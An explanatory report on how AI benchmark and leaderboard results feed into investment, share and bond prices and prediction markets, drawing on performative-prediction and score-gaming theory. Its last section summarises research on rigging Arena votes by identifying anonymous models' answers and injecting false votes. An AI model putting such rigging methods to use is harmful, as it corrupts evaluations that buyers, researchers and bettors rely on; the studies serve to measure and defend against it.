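# When AI evaluation results move markets, and how that changes what gets measured

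## How can measuring something change it?

An AI evaluation is a structured test of an AI model, with a reported result. Some evaluations test ability, such as whether a model can repair faulty software, and others test safety, such as whether it will help a user do harm. The developer is the company or laboratory that built the model, and the evaluator is the organisation that designs or runs the test and publishes the result. Researchers were once the main readers of these results, but investors, corporate buyers and gamblers now read them too and commit money based on them. Other fields have long experience with measurements that people act on, especially credit ratings, and economists and computer scientists have worked out much of the theory.

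### Benchmarks, indices and leaderboards

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models, describes one in current use in its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The benchmark, HLE-Diamond, has 1,000 questions, half on reasoning and half on knowledge. The model gets one attempt at each, a second language model checks the answers, and the score is the percentage right. Because every model answers the same questions, anyone can compare results and repeat the test cheaply. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) points out that fixed questions can also end up in the text developers use to train models, which researchers call contamination. If a model has already seen the answers, its score overstates its ability.

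A composite index averages several benchmarks into one number. Artificial Analysis computes version 5.0.1 of its Intelligence Index from nine evaluations in four categories (knowledge work, coding, science and general). Each category counts for a quarter of the index, but the weights differ within categories. FrontierCode 2.0, a set of changes to real software projects, has a weight of 15%, so ten more points on it raise the index by 1.5 points. Ten more points on GDP.pdf, which tests the reading of long documents and has a weight of 5%, raise it by half a point. The firm chooses the weights and occasionally revises them, and a developer that cares about the index can use them to work out how much a gain on each evaluation would raise its score.

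A leaderboard is a public ranking of models by score. Arena, a much-cited leaderboard formerly called Chatbot Arena and LMArena, bases its scores on visitors' votes instead of an answer key. A visitor types any request, two anonymous models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer, declares a tie or rejects both. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote and, according to Arena's *FAQ*, ignores any vote cast after the names appear. Arena's rulebook, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, requires at least 1,000 votes before a model joins the leaderboard.

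Raw win rates would mislead, since a model that mostly met weak opponents would look strong. Arena therefore fits the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 for paired comparisons. Every model gets a rating, and the chance of winning a vote depends only on the difference between two ratings:

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) / 400))

Software then finds the ratings that make the actual votes most probable. The 400 comes from chess, where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. Suppose A gets 60 of 100 votes against B, and B gets 60 of 100 against C. Odds of 60 to 40 correspond to a gap of about 70 points, so A is rated about 140 points above C and should win about 69% of votes against C, even if voters have never compared the two.

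Small gaps on this scale mean little. One Arena listing rated Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 1506 and Z.ai's GLM-5.3-Flash at 1475, a 31-point gap at which the higher-rated model would win about 54 votes in 100 against the other. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (Moondra, Lanka and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 50 points separated first place from fiftieth in May 2026, so the top model would win 57 votes in 100 against the fiftieth (the paper gives a probability of 0.53, which does not fit the scale it uses). Sampling error makes the order even less certain. In a sample ranking from LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, the 95% confidence intervals for the models in second and third place overlap, running from 1082 to 1114 and from 1078 to 1108. Arena now prints a "rank spread" beside each rank, showing the best and worst positions that the confidence intervals allow.

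The ratings also depend on assumptions about the votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) lists two: the match-ups must be an unbiased sample, and a chain of comparisons must link every model to every other. Giving each model a single rating also assumes that voters broadly agree. Moondra and colleagues split about 89,000 Arena votes by language and fitted a ranking to each group. Grok 4, in the top five overall, came last of 52 models in the ranking for Afro-Asiatic languages. Their analysis allowed groups as small as 50 votes, so any one of these ranks is weak evidence, but an Arena rating is clearly an average over the people who happened to vote.

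### Reflexivity, performativity and two laws

The investor George Soros popularised the word reflexivity for the way participants' beliefs about a market change the market, which then changes their beliefs. Applied to tests, reflexivity means that a measurement changes the thing it measures because people act on the result. Performativity is a related idea from sociology. Donald MacKenzie, in *An Engine, Not a Camera* (2006), used the term for economic theories that alter the markets they describe. His best-known case is a formula for pricing options. Traders adopted it in the 1970s, and prices then moved closer to those the formula gave.

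Both words apply whether a published belief makes itself true or false. Goodhart's law and Campbell's law concern cases where the effect is harmful. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that any pattern observed in statistics "will tend to collapse" when people try to use it to control events. The popular version, that a measure which becomes a target stops being a good measure, is a later paraphrase. The psychologist Donald Campbell argued in 1979 that the more people use a number for social decisions, the more they corrupt both the number and the activity it measures. A benchmark that no longer separates good models from bad ones would illustrate Goodhart's law. Campbell's law also covers a developer that neglects its users to raise its benchmark score.

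### Forecasts that move their own target

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) turned the idea into mathematics. In its opening example, a bank estimates that a loan applicant has a high risk of default and charges a high interest rate. The high rate makes default more likely, so the forecast helps bring about the outcome it predicts. Each model θ therefore produces its own data, D(θ), whereas textbook statistics assumes that the data stay the same whichever model the analyst chooses. The analyst should then care about the *performative risk*, the average error of θ on the data that θ produces.

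A model is performatively stable if it does at least as well as any other model on the data its use produces. An analyst who keeps retraining on fresh data stops at a stable model, because retraining then returns the same model. A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk, which is a model's error on the data that its own use would produce.

An example from the paper, with numbers added, shows the difference between the two. Without a forecast's influence, "plus" coins land heads 70% of the time and "minus" coins 30%. The analyst forecasts the chance of heads as 0.5 + θ for plus coins and 0.5 − θ for minus coins. The forecast changes the true chance, adding 0.2 × θ for plus coins and subtracting it for minus coins. An analyst unaware of this effect starts at θ = 0.2, sees plus coins land heads 74% of the time, retrains to 0.24, then to 0.248, and settles at 0.25.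 This is the stable point, because plus coins are forecast to land heads 75% of the time and do.

The optimal point is θ = 0.33, where the analyst forecasts 83% heads but the coins come up heads only 77% of the time. The exaggerated forecast makes the coins more lopsided and therefore easier to predict, so the average squared error falls from 0.1875 at the stable point to 0.1833. A forecaster rewarded only for accuracy therefore has a reason to influence the outcome as well as predict it. In general, with an original lean of μ and feedback of strength ε, the stable point is μ/(1 − ε) and the optimal point is μ/(1 − 2ε).

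Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges on a stable point if the data respond only mildly to the model and the error function is smooth and curved enough. Under similar conditions, the stable and optimal points lie close together. Without these conditions, retraining may never settle. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) stresses that a stable point can be far from the optimum. The worry for AI evaluation is that a test may be bad even when nobody sees a reason to change it.

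The survey *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025) points out that the framework assumes the data shift smoothly with the model and does not account for what the people behind the data want. The framework cannot by itself distinguish a developer that built a better model from one that only learned to score well on the test.

### Quality, gaming and stakes

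Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Muddled Information*, put the motive in. The participants in their model differ in two ways. One is the "natural action", what a participant would do if nobody were judging. The other is "gaming ability", how cheaply the participant can push the visible result upward. For an AI developer, the natural action is the score its model would earn with no special effort on the test; call it quality. Gaming covers whatever lifts the score and leaves the model no better. A companion paper, Frankel and Kartik's *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (2019), has the simplest version:

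score = quality + stakes × gaming skill

"Stakes" combines how strongly the reward depends on the score with how easy the score is to manipulate. The equation follows from a simple calculation by the developer. Each extra point brings the same reward, but each point of padding takes more effort than the last, so the developer pads the score until the effort of adding another point would outweigh the reward. Higher stakes lead developers to pad more, and the increase is largest for skilled developers.

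Suppose quality has a variance of 100 across developers, gaming skill has a variance of 1, and the two are independent. Multiplying gaming skill by the stakes multiplies its variance by the stakes squared, and the variances of independent quantities add. Quality therefore accounts for 100/(100 + stakes²) of the variance in scores.

| Stakes | Variance of scores | Share due to quality | Expected quality gap behind a 10-point score gap | Chance that the higher scorer of two is better |
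|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 | 10 points | 100% |
| 5 | 125 | 0.8 | 8 points | 85% |
| 10 | 200 | 0.5 | 5 points | 75% |
| 20 | 500 | 0.2 | 2 points | 65% |

The last column also assumes that quality and gaming skill follow bell curves. Quality is the same in every row, and only the reward for a high score changes. Frankel and Kartik concluded that a new audience can make a score less informative for the old one, which matters a good deal for AI. An engineer who picks models from a benchmark at stakes of 5 is fairly well informed. If investors begin to trade on the same benchmark and the stakes rise to 20, the engineer learns much less from the scores, even though the questions haven't changed.

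The score becomes a weaker guide to quality because developers differ in gaming skill. If they all gamed equally well, every score would rise by the same amount and the ranking would stay the same. The size of the loss also depends on the table's assumption that gaming skill is independent of quality. If good developers also tend to be good at gaming, with a correlation of 0.5, the score at stakes of 20 still accounts for 57% of the variation in quality, compared with 20% in the table.

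A reader can defend against padding by discounting the score, and Frankel and Kartik showed that the discount should be larger than the one that best fits the data. In their example, both variances are 1 and the two traits are independent. A reader who keeps re-estimating how far to trust the score ends up giving each point a weight of 0.68, but the best weight is 0.59, because developers pad less when they know the reader gives the score less weight. This is an instance of Perdomo's gap between stable and optimal. Closing it requires a reader who is large enough to influence developers and can commit to the lower weight. Competing investors can't do this, because anyone who underused the score would lose out to the rest.

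The argument that high stakes make a measure worse depends mostly on the assumption that gaming produces nothing of value. Higher stakes improve real quality when the easiest way to raise a score is to get better at what the test is meant to measure. They can also make scores more informative when the skill of preparing for a test is itself worth having. *Stakes and Signals* (Reyes, Riehl and Xu, 2024) found that higher stakes made scores more informative in Brazil, where federal universities replaced their own entrance exams with a national test, the ENEM, in different years between 2009 and 2017. Many pupils took the ENEM even where universities did not yet use it, because the government used it to grade schools, so similar pupils took the same test at low stakes in some states and high stakes in others.

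Once the test governed admission, the gap between private-school and public-school pupils widened by about 10%, as one would expect if richer families buy coaching. Yet the scores became more informative. Their correlations with staying in college and graduating rose by roughly 10 to 30%, and they also rose among students on the same degree programmes. The data on later earnings were inconclusive. Private-school pupils had improved across a wide range of skills that college also demands. A broad school exam is hard to prepare for without learning something. The same may be true of some AI benchmarks, but we can't tell which ones from the theory alone.

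### From score to money and back

In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) map a feedback loop in AI evaluation. Developers, evaluators, customers, regulators, funders and the media all respond to published results, and their responses change what later evaluations measure. They argue that capital flows to high scorers, which makes high scores even more valuable. They also turned the map into a simulation, which they treat as a source of hypotheses rather than proof because it assumes a mismatch between what benchmarks reward and what customers need.

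In the simplest case, the loop starts when an evaluator publishes a score and investors, buyers or lenders move money because of it. The developer then has a reason to build a better model, to build one that merely does well on the test, or to choose which results the public sees. The evaluator gains influence and perhaps paying customers, and both can affect what it tests and how. The test changes too, because questions leak and models' scores bunch together near the top until someone revises or replaces it. The new score can then move money as well. The loop depends on this link between scores and money, without which the stakes in Frankel and Kartik's equation would be little more than prestige. The link is hard to observe because a model's release, its evaluation scores and a move in share prices may all come within a few days of one another, and investors may have cared only about the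 release.

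## Do evaluation results move share prices?

Some AI releases have come just before large moves in share prices. Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips, lost 17% of its value in one day in January 2025, a week after the Chinese developer DeepSeek released a model called R1. In July 2026 another Chinese developer, Zhipu, lost more than a third of its value in two days as a rival's model came out. Economists have also looked for a pattern across dozens of releases, and have learned a fair amount about how investors respond to new models but very little about how they respond to evaluation scores.

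### How an event study works

An event study estimates how much a piece of news moved a price by comparing what the price did with what it would probably have done anyway. The analyst first chooses a window, the days over which to measure the move. A short window includes little unrelated news, but it misses the effect of anything that leaked early or that investors were slow to react to. AI models do leak before release, and Andrews and Farboodi (2025) point out in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* that METR, an organisation that tests models, had access to OpenAI's GPT-4.5 seven days before the public did.

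Next comes the expected return, the percentage change in price that the share would normally have shown over those days. Most analysts get it from a market model, which relates the share's past daily returns to the market's:

share's return = α + β × market's return + unexplained remainder

Here α is the share's usual return on a day when the market doesn't move, and β (beta) is how strongly the share moves with the market. A share with a beta of 2 tends to fall 2% when the market falls 1%. *The Price of Permission* (2026), an event study of shares that became eligible for certain stock indices, estimates both numbers from the trading days between 250 and 30 days before the event, which keeps early leaks out of the estimate. *Aspect-Level Obfuscated Sentiment in Thai Financial Disclosures* (2025) also uses two alternatives to this model, the share's own average return over the past year and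 a model with five factors that include company size and profitability.

The abnormal return is the actual return minus the expected one. Between the close of trading on Friday 24 January 2025 and the close on Monday 27 January, Nvidia fell 17.0% and the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, fell 1.5%. If Nvidia's beta is 2 and we ignore α, which is tiny over one day, the expected return is 2 × −1.5% = −3%, and the abnormal return is −17% − (−3%) = −14%. A beta of 1.5 would give −14.75% and a beta of 2.5 would give −13.25%, so the choice of beta matters little for a fall this large. The calculation slightly understates Nvidia's abnormal fall because Nvidia is a big part of the S&P 500 and its fall lowered the index.

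An abnormal return is the part of a share's move that the wider market does not explain, so it also includes the effect of any other news about the company that day, such as poor earnings or a war that threatens its suppliers. Economists call such news confounding. Averaging over many events helps, unless other news tends to coincide with them. If a share's unexplained daily moves have a standard deviation of 3%, a study with a one-day window needs about 35 events to distinguish an average effect of 1% from zero, and one with a three-day window needs about 100.

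### DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3

*The Reaction of Financial Markets* (Taboga, 2026), by an economist at the Bank of Italy, compares two releases by Chinese developers: DeepSeek's R1, on 20 January 2025, and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, on 16 July 2026. R1 was an open-weight model, so anyone could download and run it, and Moonshot promised to publish K3's weights as well. Taboga measured each price change from the close on the first day of the window to the close on the last, and did not adjust for moves in the overall market.

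| | DeepSeek R1, 24–27 January 2025 | Kimi K3, 15–17 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| World technology shares | −4.2% | −4.4% |
| SOX index of chip companies | −9.1% | −5.8% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Microsoft | −2.1% | −0.5% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| Amazon | +0.2% | −3.0% |
| Alphabet (Google) | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| OpenAI (futures) | n/a | −5.0% |
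| Anthropic (futures) | n/a | −1.8% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| Tencent | +1.4% | −1.3% |
| Xiaomi | +0.7% | +3.9% |
| MiniMax | n/a | −17.1% |
| Zhipu | n/a | −35.1% |

The broad indices fell by almost the same amount both times, but different companies took the losses. Adjusting for the market makes the contrast sharper. With the assumed beta of 2, Nvidia's abnormal return is −14% in January 2025 but only −1.6% in July 2026, when the market's decline accounts for most of its fall. Zhipu's loss is far too big for the market's decline to explain. World shares fell 1.7% in the July window, and even a beta of 3 would leave Zhipu with an abnormal return of −30%.

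Taboga's explanation is that investors learned different things from the two releases. R1 was about as good as OpenAI's o1 at mathematical and scientific reasoning, and much cheaper. DeepSeek charged $0.55 per million input tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) and $2.19 per million output tokens, while OpenAI charged $15 and $60 for o1-preview. DeepSeek put the cost of training the underlying model at about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research. Outside estimates were $79 million for GPT-4 and $170 million for Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model. If a model near the frontier needed so little computing, investors had been expecting far too many chip sales. Shares in chip companies fell, while shares in Meta, which buys chips in huge quantities, rose slightly. The feared drop in demand did not happen, and Nvidia's revenue rose from $44 billion in the quarter to April 2025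 to $82 billion in the same quarter a year later.

Nothing about K3 suggested that AI needed fewer chips. Moonshot charged $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. Running the whole Intelligence Index on K3 cost $2,437, 29% less than on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol but 3.8 times as much as on xAI's Grok 4.5. So investors learned mainly that one more company could sell a near-frontier model at a near-frontier price, which is worst for companies that depend on selling such models. Before K3, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 was the highest-scoring open-weight model on the Intelligence Index. Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi also develop models, but they have other businesses and many existing customers, and their shares fell only slightly or rose. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026), an exploratory event study of AI news from January to March 2026, also reports that shares fell most in the group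 of companies whose revenue the news most directly threatened.

Two releases are too few to establish this reading of the table, though it is plausible. Zhipu and MiniMax had no listed shares in January 2025, so nobody can check whether R1 would have hurt them as well. Taboga also chose the windows using market commentary on when prices had moved, which made them almost certain to contain a large move. Both windows fell in earnings season, and the July one also contained a wider fall in chip shares and a re-escalation of the war between the United States and Iran. Taboga therefore doesn't claim that the releases caused the falls, or even that the falls are upper limits on the releases' effect, because good news on the same days could have hidden part of it.

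Some of Zhipu's fall appears to have come before K3's release, which makes it harder to attribute to the model. TechWeb's *智谱跌超28% MiniMax跌超15%* (2026), a Chinese news report from 17 July, gives one-day falls of 28.49% for Zhipu and 15.62% for MiniMax. Zhipu's market value dropped by about HK$205 billion that day. Taboga's two-day figure for Zhipu is 35.1%, which implies that the shares had already lost about 9% on 16 July. But K3 came out on 17 July Beijing time, after the Hong Kong exchange had closed on the 16th. Word of the model may have leaked, or the 9% may have had some other cause. The same calculation for MiniMax gives a fall of less than 2% on 16 July.

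### Averages over many releases

Andrews and Farboodi studied US government bonds around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. They chose these four developers because they were most consistently near the top of Arena's leaderboard. They looked mainly at yields. A bond's yield is the annual return a buyer gets by holding it until it matures, and it falls when the bond's price rises. A share price depends both on the profits investors expect and on how much they value money in the future, whereas a government bond pays a fixed sum. If investors believe AI will transform the economy, they should value future money differently, and bond yields should move.

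Long-term yields fell around the releases, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. To see whether chance could explain this, Andrews and Farboodi repeated the calculation 5,000 times with random dates from the same years. For ten-year bonds, with a window of 15 trading days on either side of the release, the p-value, which is the probability of a result at least this extreme if releases had no effect, was below 0.01. They had tested many kinds of bond, which makes a chance finding more likely, and correcting for this raised the p-value to 0.039. A second test, which assumes less about how developers time their releases, gave 0.080. With 30 days on either side, the corrected p-values from the two tests were 0.132 and 0.150, too high to rule out chance.

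The falls were concentrated around 17 releases that seemed to be good news about the pace of AI. Andrews and Farboodi identified these by checking whether the median forecast on Metaculus, a forecasting website, had moved towards an earlier arrival of general AI. In the shorter window, the corrected p-value was 0.007 for those 17 releases and 0.976 for the other 13.

The 2025 version of the paper drew its main results from releases in 2023 and 2024 and used simple median changes in yields. Björkegren (2026) points out in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* that its estimates added up to a fall of 1.5 percentage points in long-term yields, at a time when those yields averaged about 4.25%. That is a surprisingly large effect for a few product launches. The July 2026 version extends the sample to the end of 2025 and moves DeepSeek from the main sample to a robustness check. Following Björkegren,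 it also uses a regression to deal with overlapping windows. With 16 release dates in 2025, the average trading day that year fell inside about two of the shorter windows. Andrews and Farboodi now consider several explanations for the falling yields, including slower expected growth and rich households putting their AI gains into safe bonds, and say their data cannot distinguish between them.

In Björkegren's own results, whether AI releases lower bond yields on average depends on which releases the analyst counts. The sample has 24 closed releases, whose developers keep the weights private, and 23 open-weight ones. Yields on 30-year bonds fell by 0.13 to 0.18 percentage points around closed releases, with p-values of 0.01 or below, and rose by 0.11 to 0.15 points around open-weight ones, with p-values between 0.04 and 0.08. When the two groups are pooled, these changes roughly cancel out.

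Both papers found little clear evidence of an effect on share prices. Andrews and Farboodi applied their method to the S&P 500 and Nvidia, and both mostly moved as they would be expected to around random dates. Björkegren found that the S&P 500 and five big technology companies did worse around open releases than around closed ones in 2023 and 2024. Over the full sample, the difference for the S&P 500 shrank to about zero, and many of the estimates were too imprecise to be very informative.

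I would be wrong to take these as strong evidence that shares ignore releases.

The tests have little statistical power. For shares, Andrews and Farboodi used a window of 61 trading days. If Nvidia's price typically moves 3% a day, chance alone could shift the average price change over 30 such windows by about 8% in either direction, so the test could easily miss a real effect of 5%.

In *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026) measured AI use from the records of OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to hundreds of models. They estimated how closely each company's share price followed the growth in use, and sorted companies into five groups by this exposure. For 29 model releases by Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI, the shares of the most exposed group outperformed those of the least exposed by 1.7% between the release and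 five trading days later. After they adjusted for five standard factors and for momentum (the tendency of shares that have recently done well to keep rising), the gap was 0.9% and significant only at the 10% level. The response to 36 releases by other developers was weaker.

Releases do seem to matter here, since the same gap averages only 0.34% a week when weeks with releases by those five developers are left out. But most of the exposed companies are not AI developers. The most exposed company in the S&P 500 is AppLovin, which sells advertising software, and the travel company Expedia is also near the top. The 1.7% is therefore weak evidence of what a developer gains from a good model. Borri and colleagues also sorted releases by company, so the split between the 29 releases and the other 36 can't be used as a split by score. They put xAI's releases among the 36, while Andrews and Farboodi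 counted xAI among the four leaders.

### Separating the score from the release

On release day investors learn that a model exists, how well it scores, what it costs and who can use it, and the publicity may bring in traders who know none of these details. As background to the falls in Zhipu and MiniMax shares, TechWeb cited the launch of K3, its 2.8 trillion parameters, its results against other models and its first place on Arena's leaderboard for front-end coding. Because all of this can affect a share price at once, the price change alone doesn't show how much of it was due to the evaluation results.

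DeepSeek published R1's benchmark scores with the model on 20 January 2025, but prices moved mainly between 24 and 27 January, after adoption figures and outside analyses had circulated. This delay suggests that the scores alone did not move prices. R1 and K3 also both scored close to the best models of their day, yet Nvidia fell nearly four times as far after R1, and the most obvious difference between the two is cost. Scores probably still mattered, because a cheap model that scored badly would not have alarmed investors. If investors ignore any release without a good score, developers have a strong reason to get one, even if the score never moves a price by itself.

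Taboga writes that "benchmarks are what markets observe" but does not test the claim. He advises investors to look beyond leaderboard ranks to factors such as distribution, customer relationships and computing capacity. Moonshot ran short of computing capacity within days of releasing K3 and temporarily had to stop taking new subscribers.

Björkegren came closest to testing scores directly. One comparison split releases at the median Arena score, and another split them by how far each model was from the leader at release. Neither consistently explained the movements in 30-year bond yields. This is only weak evidence against a large effect of scores on bonds, because the scores came from an August 2025 snapshot of the leaderboard, so for older models they are not the scores investors saw at the time. Prices also respond to surprises, so a high score that everybody expected should not move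 them. A proper test would need the gap between the actual and expected scores, which none of these studies measures.

Publicity is just as hard to isolate. Borri and colleagues tried controlling for Google searches about AI when they estimated each company's exposure, and the most exposed shares still beat the least exposed by 0.69% a week. But that check covers the average week, not the days around a release.

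The effect of the evaluation score is also hard to isolate for Moonshot's next big release, K3.1 Pro, which came out on Friday 23 October 2026 in the United States, when it was already Saturday in China. It scored about 55 on the Intelligence Index, 11 points more than K3, according to Huxiu's *Kimi最大迷思是，它什么都想要，但卡是有限的* (2026), and Moonshot cut the price by about a third. DeepSeek and MiniMax had released new models on 17 and 19 October. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, reported that the model had overtaken OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the index, and that the launch came amid allegations about paid influencers. Caixin's *Kimi迭代3万亿参数大模型 首次推出Pro版本模型* (2026) recalled that K3 had shaken the market in July, but no event study of K3.1 Pro appears to have been published. Zhipu and MiniMax trade in Hong Kong, where the exchange did not reopen until Monday,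 so investors there had the weekend to consider the score and the price cut together.

A much better test would use a case in which a model's score changed but the model did not, so that there would be no new product, price cut or launch campaign that could also move the share price. For example, the same K3 model scored 57 on the Intelligence Index in July 2026 and about 44 in October, after Artificial Analysis had revised the index. No published study appears to have used a case like this.

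The design of *The Price of Permission* would suit a study of this question. The paper compares shares that became eligible for two families of stock index with similar shares that stayed ineligible, and it measures abnormal returns both when the change was announced and when it became visible four weeks later. An AI version could compare developers whose models rose in rank when an evaluator revised its evaluation with those whose models fell. If the evaluator adds new tests, a change in rank may be real news about the models, and investors would be right to respond. If it only changes the weights on tests whose results are already public, investors could already have worked out the new score, so a price move would be good evidence that they trade on the headline number.

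It is hard to test whether evaluation results move share prices, mainly because few shares are suitable. In July 2026 investors could bet on Anthropic and OpenAI only through futures on cryptocurrency exchanges, and Taboga warns that thin trading may make those prices less informative. Alphabet, Meta and Alibaba have listed shares, but AI models are only one of their many businesses. Zhipu and MiniMax are among the few listed companies whose value depends mostly on their models, but two companies are a small sample.

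## Where else does a score decide who gets paid?

On the prediction markets Polymarket and Kalshi, people can buy contracts on which model or company will lead an AI leaderboard at a stated hour. A contract pays $1 if the named model or company leads and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 60 cents implies a chance of roughly 60%. The leaderboard result directly decides who gets paid, whereas with share prices it is hard to tell which piece of news investors acted on. Companies and governments that buy AI also consult scores, but most have other information and can ignore a result they don't trust.

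### Contracts that settle on a leaderboard

Under Kalshi's *TOPMODEL* terms, a contract on a named model pays if that model is first on Arena's text leaderboard at 10 a.m. Eastern time on a given date. Polymarket's main monthly contract names a company, and any eligible model from that company can win it. Both exchanges use the leaderboard with "style control" off, according to DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November's best AI model* (2026). Style control statistically adjusts the scores to try to remove the advantage that voters give long or heavily formatted answers.

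| Contract | Who can win it | Time of check (Eastern) | Decided by | If tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kalshi, TOPMODEL | One named model | 10 a.m. on the date | Rank (UB) | Higher score, then more votes, then earlier release |
| Kalshi, TOPAI | Any model from one company | 10 a.m. every day until a deadline | Rank (UB) | No payment |
| Polymarket, August 2025 | Any model from one company | Noon on 31 August | Score | Company first in the alphabet |
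| Polymarket, December 2026 | Any eligible model from one company | Noon on 31 December | Rank | Higher score, including hidden decimals, then company first in the alphabet |

A model's Rank (UB), or upper bound, is one plus the number of models whose confidence intervals lie entirely above its own, so several models can share first place. The model with the highest score is always one of them, because no other interval can lie entirely above its own, and it wins the tie-break on score. A TOPMODEL contract therefore pays on the highest score, even when the lead is smaller than the sampling error. Kalshi's *TOPAI* terms don't pay on a tie, so under them a company needs a lead larger than the sampling error.

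On 24 November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led the text leaderboard with 1,539 points, and another Google model, Argon, was second with 1,528. That gap means Carbon would win about 52 votes in 100 against Argon. The order of the two decides which contract pays on Kalshi, while Polymarket's Google contract pays whichever of them is first. Kalshi also doesn't list every model. All of its listed models lost in July, September and October 2026, while Polymarket paid out on Anthropic for July and September and on Google for October.

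DeFi Rate's monthly figures add up to about $202 million of trading on Polymarket and $11.8 million on Kalshi between August 2025 and October 2026. The exchanges count volume differently, and a contract can change hands many times, so the totals overstate the money at risk. Polymarket's monthly volume peaked at $36.3 million in December 2025 and had fallen to $4.2 million by October 2026.

The style control setting probably decided the August 2025 contracts. OpenAI released GPT-5 that month, and its strongest version took first place on Arena, according to *Worth Knowing*, a bulletin from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre. Yet both exchanges paid out on Google. Polymarket's rules, copied in Accrue's *Which company has best AI model end of August?*, specify scores with style control off, but Arena's default view has it on. Raab (2025) reported in the newspaper Mint that a day trader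 made $10,000 in a few hours by betting against GPT-5, after noticing that others were misreading a ranking site. For December 2025, Polymarket offered a parallel contract with style control on, according to Accrue's *Which company has top AI model end of December?*.

Contracts can also pay on other features of a score. Kalshi's *OAIGOOGLE* (2024), a filing with the US derivatives regulator, proposed bets on the point gap between the best OpenAI and Google models. Polymarket has offered a contract on the score xAI's next model will have when it enters Arena, according to the data site Struct. Some of these markets are tiny. A contract on the best model on 20 June 2026 drew 105 traders and about $8,000.

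Kalshi also has a contract that settles on the coding average of LiveBench instead of an Arena score. LiveBench's maintainers regularly rewrite the questions so that models can't memorise the answers. In August 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led with 85.99, two points ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to 商傳媒's *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (2026), a Taiwanese news report. Traders priced Anthropic at nearly 60 cents, but an eight-member expert panel gave it only a 35% chance of leading at the end of the year. Visitors' votes can't move this score, but the developers and the maintainers who choose the next questions can.

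### Who gains from moving a rank?

A developer wants a high rank for the publicity and the customers, and can earn it by building a better model. A bettor can't improve the model, so anything a bettor does to raise its score is what Frankel and Kartik call gaming, and adds nothing to quality. Bettors can also profit from pushing a model down, and they need the false ranking to last only until the exchange checks it. Under Kalshi's terms, revisions to the leaderboard after the contract expires don't count. The exchange can review an outcome before paying, but if Arena finds and removes the false votes a week later, the exchange will already have paid the wrong people.

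Insiders can profit without changing the ranking. A developer's staff know when a model will come out and may know how it did in private tests on Arena, and Arena's staff could see a change in the ratings before the public does. On paper, Kalshi bars both groups. Solflare's *Which companies will have a top-ranked AI model this year?*, a third-party listing of a Kalshi market, lists rules that forbid trading by employees of the organisation that supplies the result and by anyone with important non-public information about it.

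No published case appears to have established that anyone rigged Arena to win a bet, or traded on inside knowledge of a model release. The closest is a criminal case about bets on search trends. US prosecutors allege that a Google security engineer made more than $1 million on Polymarket by using confidential data about what people were searching for on Google (ABC News, *Google information security engineer charged with using inside information to make $1M*, 2026). The charges suggest that staff at a large AI developer can be tempted by these markets.

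Regulators and exchanges have begun to respond. In February 2026 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates US derivatives, warned that it can prosecute insider trading and manipulation in prediction markets. The lawyers Giancarlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) write in *CFTC Issues Prediction Markets Enforcement Advisory* that the warning followed two disciplinary cases on Kalshi. According to 商傳媒's *Google工程師靠內部數據狂賺120萬美元 預測市場爆發內線交易危機* (2026), Kalshi has since required traders in some sensitive markets to disclose where they work and has set up a channel for whistleblowers.

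### How many votes would it take?

Because Arena's match-ups are anonymous, someone rigging the votes first has to work out which model wrote which answer. Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, found that simple software could recognise a chosen model's answers with more than 95% accuracy. They then added false votes to a copy of about 1.7 million real votes and recalculated the ranking, without touching the live site.

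It took 696 false votes to lift the second-placed model to first, and 3,127 to lift the fifth-placed model there. The simulated cheat voted only when the chosen model appeared, which was rare, so the 696 votes required about 45,000 conversations with the site, or 1,500 a day for a month. A site that limits each user's activity has a good chance of detecting this, unless the cheat controls many accounts.

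Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) showed in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* that a cheat can raise a model's rank even by voting in match-ups between other models, because Arena fits all the ratings together. In idealised tests, 20,000 false votes raised a model by about ten places when spread across every match-up, but by about four when limited to match-ups that included the model. In a more realistic simulation, with 25 models and software guessing their identities, the best method gave an average gain of about five places. Most of the promoted models started far down the table, though, so these results are weaker evidence about first place, which most bets depend on.

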